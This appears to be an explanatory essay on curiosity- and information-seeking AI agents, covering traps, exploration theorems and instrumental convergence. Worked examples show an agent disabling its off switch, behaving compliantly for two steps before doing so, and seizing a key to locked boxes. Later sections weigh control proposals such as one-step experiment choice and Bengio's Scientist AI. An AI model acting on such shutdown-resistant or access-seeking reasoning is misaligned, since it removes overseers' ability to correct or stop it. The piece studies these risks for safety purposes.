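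Ring and Orseau argue for this but don't prove it, and their argument applies to an agent that already knows how its actions will turn out but is still scored as a learner. They conclude only that the agent won't use the box consistently, so it might still use it occasionally. Their knowledge-seeking agent also has a utility function close to the Square agent's. If the box had access to true randomness, that agent might use it to fill its observations with random noise, while the Kullback-Leibler agent would have nothing to learn from the noise.

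In a similar experiment, Aslanides tested an approximation of the Bayesian reward maximizer in an environment with a tile that would alter the agent so that every observation brought the maximum reward. The agent searched for the dispenser until the tile came within its planning horizon of six steps, then went straight to the tile and ignored everything else.

The delusion box matters for agency because it distinguishes agents that care about a signal from agents that care about the world behind it. A reward maximizer with a delusion box has no further reason to care about the world, except that something in it might take the box away, while a knowledge-seeker keeps investigating its real surroundings.

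### Why curiosity can still kill the cat

Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or "incapacitated", which seems to contradict the result about traps. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world, its expected return approaches the best return possible from wherever it is by then. An agent at the bottom of a pit meets this standard if it does as well as any agent could there.

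The proof starts from the fact that such an agent must try everything again and again. Suppose the agent touches a live wire ten times, gets nothing good from it, and never touches it again. Some computable world matches the real one exactly up to that point, but there the eleventh touch brings the maximum reward forever. The agent has the same evidence in both worlds, so it would behave the same way in both, and in the second it would miss the best option forever. To keep its guarantee, it must go on touching the wire. The proof also needs Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven Assumption, that nothing in the real world gives near-maximal reward forever. Without it, an agent that had already found such a reward could stop looking and still keep its guarantee.

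If each touch has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving 1,000 touches is at most about 0.004%, and it keeps falling towards zero. The agent can avoid this only by losing access to everything that could destroy it, which would also take away most of a real-world agent's abilities. The paper calls such an agent incapacitated. It also proves a slightly weaker result for agents whose performance approaches the optimum only on average over time.

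One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

The proof does not carry over to a pure knowledge-seeker. It depends on a world that might give the maximum reward forever, and no world can provide information forever to an agent whose prior has finite entropy. The two results are about different goals, because a knowledge-seeker considers what it would lose by being trapped, whereas the guarantee that Cohen and colleagues study does not depend on what the agent has already lost.

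It seems harder to explain why their result also covers BayesExp and Inq, two reward-seeking agents that explore by following a knowledge-seeker's policy. Unlike a full knowledge-seeker, they follow it only on expeditions of limited length, and each expedition is scored only by what it teaches within that length. A one-step expedition into a sealed cell isn't penalized for the learning it prevents, because that learning would have come later. A full knowledge-seeker counts the later learning too, at least as far as its horizon and discount factor allow, so the shorter its horizon, the less cautious it is about entering the cell.

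The trapdoor shows that the knowledge-seeking agent isn't safe either. Orseau and colleagues' result means that it avoids traps it can foresee, but it may still enter one to learn about it.

In a forum discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one commenter objected that the paper's proof is about doing well in every possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter argued that someone who knows these laws won't change could behave optimally without exploring so exhaustively. The respondent agreed that an agent could follow the best policy for the real world, but said that under more realistic uncertainty it must still either give up some knowledge or risk destroying itself. The objection does weaken the theorem as a forecast, since a designer need not demand a guarantee that covers every computable world. AIXI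 has no such guarantee and may decide that more exploration isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable.

Their own solution is an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. The more information it expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to hand control to a mentor, who might be a person. Mentee therefore gets some of the benefit of curiosity without choosing the dangerous experiments itself. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often.

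### When information gain picks the best exploration

Viteri and colleagues ask whether the policy that earns the most reward for learning also explores best. By their standard, one policy explores at least as well as another if someone with only the first policy's record could convincingly imitate the second's record, whichever world is the real one.

In their alarm environment, an agent that inspects the machine can imitate the record of one that keeps the random display on, because it knows the rule behind the display. An agent that skips the inspection cannot imitate the inspection's answer about whether the alarm will ever ring, because the alarm might still ring no matter how long it has been silent. Any imitation will therefore give the wrong answer at least half the time in some possible world.

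A reward for empowerment, like a reward for surprise, favours skipping the inspection, because the agent's button presses affect the display only while the display is running. Information gain favours inspecting, both with any discount factor below 1 and over any finite number of steps.

But this advantage disappears if the agent adds up its information gain forever without discounting. The prior gives a probability of 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 to one that rings at the second, and so on, so its entropy is 2 bits. An agent that inspects gets 1 bit at once and, on average, another from learning when the alarm rings. An agent that only listens also ends up with 2 bits, because it either hears the alarm or becomes almost certain that it never will. After ten silent opportunities, it gives a later alarm a probability of 1 in 1,025. The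 two policies therefore tie, although only inspecting can answer the question reliably in every world. The listening agent's average uncertainty shrinks to zero, but its worst-case accuracy remains no better than guessing.

The size of the change in belief is another natural measure of learning, and it can favour a policy that learns less. Viteri and colleagues imagine 16 equally likely worlds, described by four unknown bits. One option reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals only three, one at a time. The table compares the total undiscounted reward from each option under four ways of scoring a change in belief.

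| Reward for a change in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (sum of squared changes in probability) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger (sum of squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute (sum of the sizes of the changes) | 1.88 | 3 |

Hellinger and Absolute rewards favour the three bits. They measure how far the agent's beliefs move, and several small moves can add up to more than one large one. Each halving of the list of worlds earns an Absolute reward of 1, so three halvings earn 3, while going from 16 worlds to one in a single step earns only 1.88. An agent with this reward would prefer to learn an answer in steps, even if it never received the last part. Orseau and colleagues had already studied rewards of this type in 2013, so choosing the Kullback-Leibler measure for the knowledge-seeker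 makes a real difference to what the agent prefers.

Information gain avoids the problem because its expected total depends only on where the beliefs start and end. The expected Brier reward has the same property. Viteri and colleagues prove that every reward of this type ranks a better exploring policy strictly higher if three conditions hold:

- The agent considers finitely many worlds and has finitely many possible actions and observations.
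- Its prior gives every one of those worlds some probability.
- It adds up its rewards without discounting and without a time limit.

The alarm example doesn't meet the first condition because the alarm could ring after any delay. Orseau and colleagues' knowledge-seeker doesn't meet it either, because its list contains every world a computer could simulate. Viteri and colleagues extend the result to some infinite lists, but only under further restrictions.

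Trained agents usually violate the third condition. Suppose an agent can gain either 3 bits of information now or 4 bits after 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later 4 bits are worth only about 2.4, so the agent takes the 3. In the alarm environment, however, discounting makes the agent inspect at the start. Whether discounting helps or hurts depends on the environment, and an agent still learning about its environment cannot always tell which it will do.

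In some worlds no policy explores completely, whatever its reward. Viteri and colleagues give the example of two unknown bits, where the agent's first action reveals one and makes the other impossible to learn. Because nothing happens after that, Orseau and colleagues' knowledge-seeker would soon predict the result of each remaining action perfectly, but it would never learn the other bit.

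## Whether seeking information gives an agent reasons to persist, gain control and avoid shutdown

An ideal knowledge-seeker avoids being locked in a sealed cell as long as it has enough left to learn outside. It has the same reason to avoid permanent shutdown, which would also stop it from learning. This is the core of the argument that seeking information produces instrumental goals. The agent also has a reason to acquire better instruments, more computing power and access to locked rooms, because these would let it learn more.

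Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the general form of this argument in a 2016 talk, which MIRI published as *AI Alignment*. A traveller starts with a ride to the airport whether the destination is Toronto or Tokyo. Similarly, he argues, an agent that maximizes paperclips and one that maximizes diamonds both do better if they have more resources and nobody shuts them off. If he is right, an agent that maximizes what it learns should also start by gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

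### Ten boxes and a switch

Suppose an agent faces ten closed boxes, each hiding a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It can open one box per step, and its only reward is information gain, so opening a box gives a reward of 1 bit. After step 3, a technician will switch the agent off for good. The agent can disable the switch instead of opening a box, but only on step 1.

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that complies opens three boxes and earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. An agent that disables the switch earns nothing on step 1 and then opens all ten boxes on steps 2 to 11:

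0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 5.86

The policy with the highest return therefore disables the switch, although the reward has no term for the switch or survival. Both policies open a box on steps 2 and 3. By disabling the switch, the agent loses the bit it would have gained on step 1 but opens eight more boxes from step 4 onwards.

A shorter horizon or fewer boxes would remove the motive. Below a discount factor of about 0.69, those eight boxes are together worth less than the one on step 1, so the agent complies. With only three boxes, disabling the switch only delays the same three bits by a step, so the agent never gains by it.

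| Discount factor | Comply | Disable, ten boxes | Disable, three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 5.86 | 2.44 |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 9.47 | 2.94 |

The agent therefore has this motive only if its horizon is long and it has enough left to learn, but four boxes are enough at a discount factor of 0.9. An endless supply of boxes would lower the threshold for the discount factor only from 0.69 to 0.68.

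The agent does better by disabling the switch whenever it thinks the chance that the technician will shut it down is above about 17%, so it doesn't have to be sure that the shutdown is coming.

The example is more worrying if the agent can reach the switch on any of the first three steps. Its best plan is then to open two boxes, disable the switch on step 3 and open the other eight, so for two steps it behaves exactly like an agent that will comply. This plan earns 6.05 and beats complying at any discount factor above about 0.50.

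Similar arithmetic applies to tools and access. Suppose there is no switch and the agent can spend one step building a tool that opens two boxes at a time. Building it raises the return from 6.51 to 7.37. Without discounting, both plans earn 10 bits, so a perfectly patient agent with unlimited time has no reason to build a tool that only saves time. By contrast, a more patient agent gains more from access. If a technician keeps five of the boxes locked and the agent can take the key in one step, taking it raises the return from 4.10 to 6.27 at the original discount rate, and by more if the agent is more patient.

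No published experiment appears to have given an agent trained only on curiosity an off switch it could disable. The game-playing agents and the humanoid that learned to avoid dying or falling did not face a comparable shutdown, because they kept learning after every restart.

This experiment is hard to run because an agent that learns by trial and error cannot learn from its own permanent shutdown, after which it gets no more training. It would have to foresee what it would lose, as an agent that plans in a world model might, or train over many short lives with its beliefs reset at the start of each. The experimenters would also have to let the agent get used to the switch beforehand, since a curious agent might press it to see what happens. They could then vary the number of boxes. An agent that disables the switch when there are ten boxes but not when there are three is protecting its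 learning, while one that disables it in both cases has some other reason.

### Puzzles that the agent sets itself

An agent rewarded only for learning what is in ten boxes loses nothing by being shut down once it has opened them all. If it could keep filling new boxes for itself to open, shutting it down would always deprive it of further reward.

This objection was first raised against compression progress, Schmidhuber's proposal to reward an agent for finding shorter descriptions of its past experience. In his talk, Yudkowsky recalls hearing Schmidhuber present it at a conference as the one goal an advanced AI would need, because both science and art compress experience. Yudkowsky replied that the agent could earn far more reward by building a machine that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. The key would let the agent compress a long, random-looking record to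 almost nothing at once.

Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, describes a similar puzzle, which he credits to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator turns a secret seed of n bits into 2ⁿ bits of output. With a seed of 20 bits, the output is about a million bits long, and an agent that cannot see the pattern has to store all of it. Once the agent looks up the seed, it can replace the million bits with 20 bits and a short program. Each extra bit in the seed doubles the reward, but most people would find the exercise very dull.

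Looks also shows when the trick fails. An agent that isn't penalized for computing time could try every possible seed until one matched the start of the output. It would never need to store the million bits, so looking up the seed would save it nothing. If computing time carries a small penalty that grows with its logarithm, the seed saves at most a few bits. But Schmidhuber meant his reward for agents with limited computing power, which cannot try every seed and would collect the full million bits of reward.

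Looks suggests giving no weight to compressing such sequences and more weight to compressing things like books and human faces. That would stop the trick, but the designer would be deciding which knowledge matters, and the agent would no longer be seeking learning for its own sake. The idea of compression progress is still in use. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) defines what is interesting by the compression progress expected from it, and describes finding it as a bottleneck on the way to AI systems that improve themselves.

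These puzzles matter for agency mainly because making them takes hardware and electricity, and more of both would let an agent make longer sequences. An agent that earns reward this way would also always have a reason to stay on.

The trick does not work when the reward is information gain about a fixed set of unknowns. Suppose the agent with ten boxes builds an eleventh, has a machine put a random bit inside, and opens it. The bit reveals nothing about the original ten, so the reward is zero. The expected total reward is still at most 10 bits, because of the bound on information gain over a finite list of hypotheses. If the agent doesn't know how the machine works, it can learn that only once.

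What counts as a fixed unknown depends on the agent's list of possible worlds. If every world on the list is deterministic, each one specifies in advance how every coin will land. Each flip then rules out half the remaining worlds and gives the agent one bit of information. Such an agent can keep gaining information by flipping coins. The total is still bounded, but only by the entropy of the list, which may be enormous.

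Looser rewards don't have this protection. An agent rewarded for prediction error can build its own noisy TV. One rewarded for learning progress needs patterns that it can learn, but it can make those too. Suppose it spends one step painting a new pattern on a wall, earns 1 on the next step by learning it, and then repeats the process. With a discount factor of 0.9, being switched off just before painting would lose it 4.74 in discounted future reward, and the loss is the same for the thousandth pattern as for the first. The approximations of information gain that researchers use in training, such as VIME's bonus divided by its recent median, aren't guaranteed to stay within the bound either.

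### Limiting the motive

The agent will eventually have no reason to resist shutdown, because total information is limited. This reply to the shutdown argument does little to show that the agent won't resist before then. In the version where the agent can disable the switch on step 3, it does so whenever at least two boxes are still closed, and allows shutdown only when one is left.

The agent would still disable the switch if each box held only a hundredth of a bit, because disabling would earn 0.0586 bits and complying 0.0271. The limit therefore doesn't make the motive fade gradually. The step the agent gives up to disable the switch would also have earned little. An agent with other goals might not disable a switch for 0.03 bits, but an agent that only wants to learn has no other goal to pursue instead.

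Yudkowsky gives the example of a robot that fills a cauldron and has utility 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The robot can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, so it keeps pouring to raise the probability slightly, even though its goal looks like one it can finish. A knowledge-seeker with imperfect sensors is in the same position, because it can always open a box again to check what it saw.

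The limit can help a designer set a penalty for disabling the switch. If the agent can't be expected to learn more than 10 bits, a penalty of 10 bits outweighs anything it could gain by disabling the switch, whatever its discount factor. The penalty works only for ways of disabling the switch that the designer thought to include.

Another reply is that an epistemic objective does not favour any final state of the world. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to control the future, even after its own shutdown, so that nobody melts them down. A knowledge-seeker does not care what happens to a box after opening it. That probably makes it less dangerous in one respect, since it has no reason to guard its past achievements. But the agent in the example still tries to stay on and get access, because both help it learn. Its indifference also gives it no reason to leave people or property as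 it found them.

The most effective reply is to remove planning. A program that picks one experiment at a time from an approved list, and scores each only by the information it would yield, behaves like an agent with a discount factor of zero. Disabling the off switch yields no information on that step, so the program opens a box instead. It always complies with shutdown, however many boxes are left.

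Planning only one step ahead has drawbacks. When Sekar and colleagues limited their agent in this way, it did hardly better than one acting at random, because finding something new often takes several steps in which the agent learns nothing. The limit also removes caution about traps, since the agent ignores any later learning that an experiment would prevent.

The safety of one-step choice also depends on how large an experiment on the approved list can be and on who checks the list. Suppose the list includes "disconnect the switch, then open all ten boxes". A one-step program scores this at 10 bits and picks it over any single box. The program doesn't need to look ahead, because the experiment already contains the plan.

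### What the theorems add

The box example shows that the motive can arise, but not how common it is. Philosophers have tried to work that out by asking what we should expect an agent to do when we don't know its goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries open to it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set. He imagines an agent with randomly generated goals, with no outcome more likely than another to be its favourite. He proves that if one situation offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, this agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

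Survival fits this definition. A dead agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it, and a living agent can usually get the same result by doing nothing. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway. So Tarsney's result supports the claim that almost any agent has a reason to seek information as a means. A knowledge-seeker, by contrast, wants information for its own sake, and because we know its goal, we don't need to average over random goals.

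His proof leaves out agents that value every outcome equally, which he says seem not to be genuine agents. A knowledge-seeker values every outcome equally once it has opened every box and has nothing left to learn, so the theorem stops covering it at that point.

Tarsney stresses that the result also has limits. Real choices usually open some options and close others, as when the agent gives up a step to disable the switch, and the theorem may not rank such choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first path, while an agent that likes only one prefers the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of power can predict such choices without more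 information about the agent's goals. He expects the theorem to be most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, and much less so where many rivals check one another.

Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who model the world as a set of states, each with a fixed reward. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, while a running agent can reach many. If we swap the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting arrangements favour staying on as shutting down.

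Thorstad answers with a puzzle he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. The theorem now implies that most agents would enter Dreamland. If they would, we have an easy way to neutralize them. If they would instead recognize Dreamland as shutdown under another name, we learn little about what agents do by counting the states they can reach.

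Whether a curious agent would enter Dreamland depends on its reward. An agent rewarded for prediction error would enter if the sheep were random enough, because they would keep rewarding it as a noisy TV does. An agent rewarded for information gain would avoid a place with nothing to learn, however many states it had. The theorem could not predict this difference because it assumes that each state always gives the same reward, whereas a box gives information only the first time the agent opens it.

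Thorstad's main complaint is that even if many agents would value power, it doesn't follow that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He writes that he has uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. This is a good reply for agents with many values, but not for an agent that only wants to learn. Such an agent would be held back only by the drawbacks of acting and by how much it had left to learn.

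He also reports that GPT-4o, asked to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. A language model can apply human values to a badly stated goal, although its answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do. But a curiosity reward is a number that training increases, not an instruction that a model can interpret sensibly, so whether this reply applies to a curious agent depends on what else the agent has learned.

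### An AI that only proposes experiments

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building AI that explains the world without acting in it. Their "Scientist AI" has a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. By their definition, an agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world, and they want to keep only the intelligence.

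They still want the system to design experiments. It assigns probabilities to a range of theories, and a generator proposes experiments that would help distinguish between them. The higher an experiment's expected information gain, the more often the generator proposes it. To train the generator with less computation, a second network learns to estimate this gain by training on simulated cases. Each case contains a candidate experiment, a theory, and an outcome that the theory predicts. People then carry out the experiments and add the results to the data. Another copy of the system acts as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an experiment would do harm, so that people can reject dangerous ones.

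This is the one-step choice from an approved list, and for the same reason it gives the system no motive to avoid shutdown. The generator's score for a proposal depends on the simulated gain from that experiment, not on whether the system is still running next week, so its training gives it no reason to disable an off switch.

Bengio and colleagues describe several ways that agency could return. They accept an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke that even a system that only answers questions acts on the world indirectly, through the people who use its answers. If such a system were trained to be accurate over the long run, one good strategy would be to make the world more predictable. Whether an agent has a reason to burn the boxes depends on how its objective is worded. An agent scored on how few unknown bits remain in the world could burn them, but one scored on what it learns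 about the ten bits would do worse by burning them, because it could then never learn what the bits were.

Bengio and colleagues also worry that an AI designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information. They propose forbidding experiments that involve tampering and having the system reason about an imaginary world in which its own computations have no effect. Yudkowsky's talk describes a general weakness in such rules, which he calls the nearest unblocked strategy. When designers forbid one bad plan, a strong search tends to find a similar one that the rule doesn't cover. The guardrail is meant to catch such plans, but it has to classify them as harmful to do so. Bengio and colleagues say that the emergence of agency needs more research.

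Their warning about memory seems the most important. They write that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its next question would turn it into an agent, so each question should start from a clean copy. But the research cycle adds every result to the data. The cycle is not an agent because people decide which experiments to run and no part of it is scored on learning over many rounds. If a laboratory automated the experiments and kept whichever generator led to the most discoveries in a year, it would be selecting for long-run learning, and the argument about the switch would apply again.

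### The claim that a curious AI would be safe

Elon Musk has taken the opposite view. In July 2023, while launching his AI company xAI, he said that building a "maximally curious" AI was probably the safest approach, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together were probably less interesting than people.

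This argument has some merit. People are like boxes in the example that nobody has finished opening, and an information-seeking agent that destroys one loses what it could still have learned from it. Thorstad reports a related argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering humans might reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. Both are reasons for a curious AI not to wipe people out carelessly.

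Scott Alexander answered Musk the same month on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, but this usually turns out badly for the flies. An AI that found people interesting might let half of them flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Or it might scan everyone, run simulations from the scans, and have no further use for the people themselves. The objection is sound because a reward for learning about people does not depend on how they fare.

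Alexander also expects a knowledge-seeker's interest in people to run out. Researchers have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to other experiments once they knew. The bound on information gain that would eventually make a knowledge-seeker indifferent to its own shutdown would also make it indifferent to the people it had finished studying.

Musk's comparison of people with moons depends on which reward "curious" refers to. An agent rewarded for prediction error would get more reward from a screen of static than from either. Similarly, Alexander says that random noise is more complex than humans, and he suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity are better satisfied by something boring than by anything people care about. Rewarding information gain about fixed unknowns avoids the problem with noise, but the ranking then depends on which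 questions the designer chose. An AI might learn more from fingerprints than from anything people value in themselves.

He also doubts that anyone could train an AI to have exactly the intended curiosity. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. An AI that explored ruined cities and distant moons in training might have the goal of knowing the position of every atom in the solar system. It could achieve this by emptying the solar system, much as an agent scored on remaining uncertainty could burn the boxes.

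Alexander's last objection is about the off switch. If Musk built an AI to follow his orders, he could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it started cutting people up. If he made curiosity its final goal, he would lose that option. An order to stop would matter to such an AI only for its effect on what it could learn, and with a long horizon and much left to learn, stopping would mean learning less.
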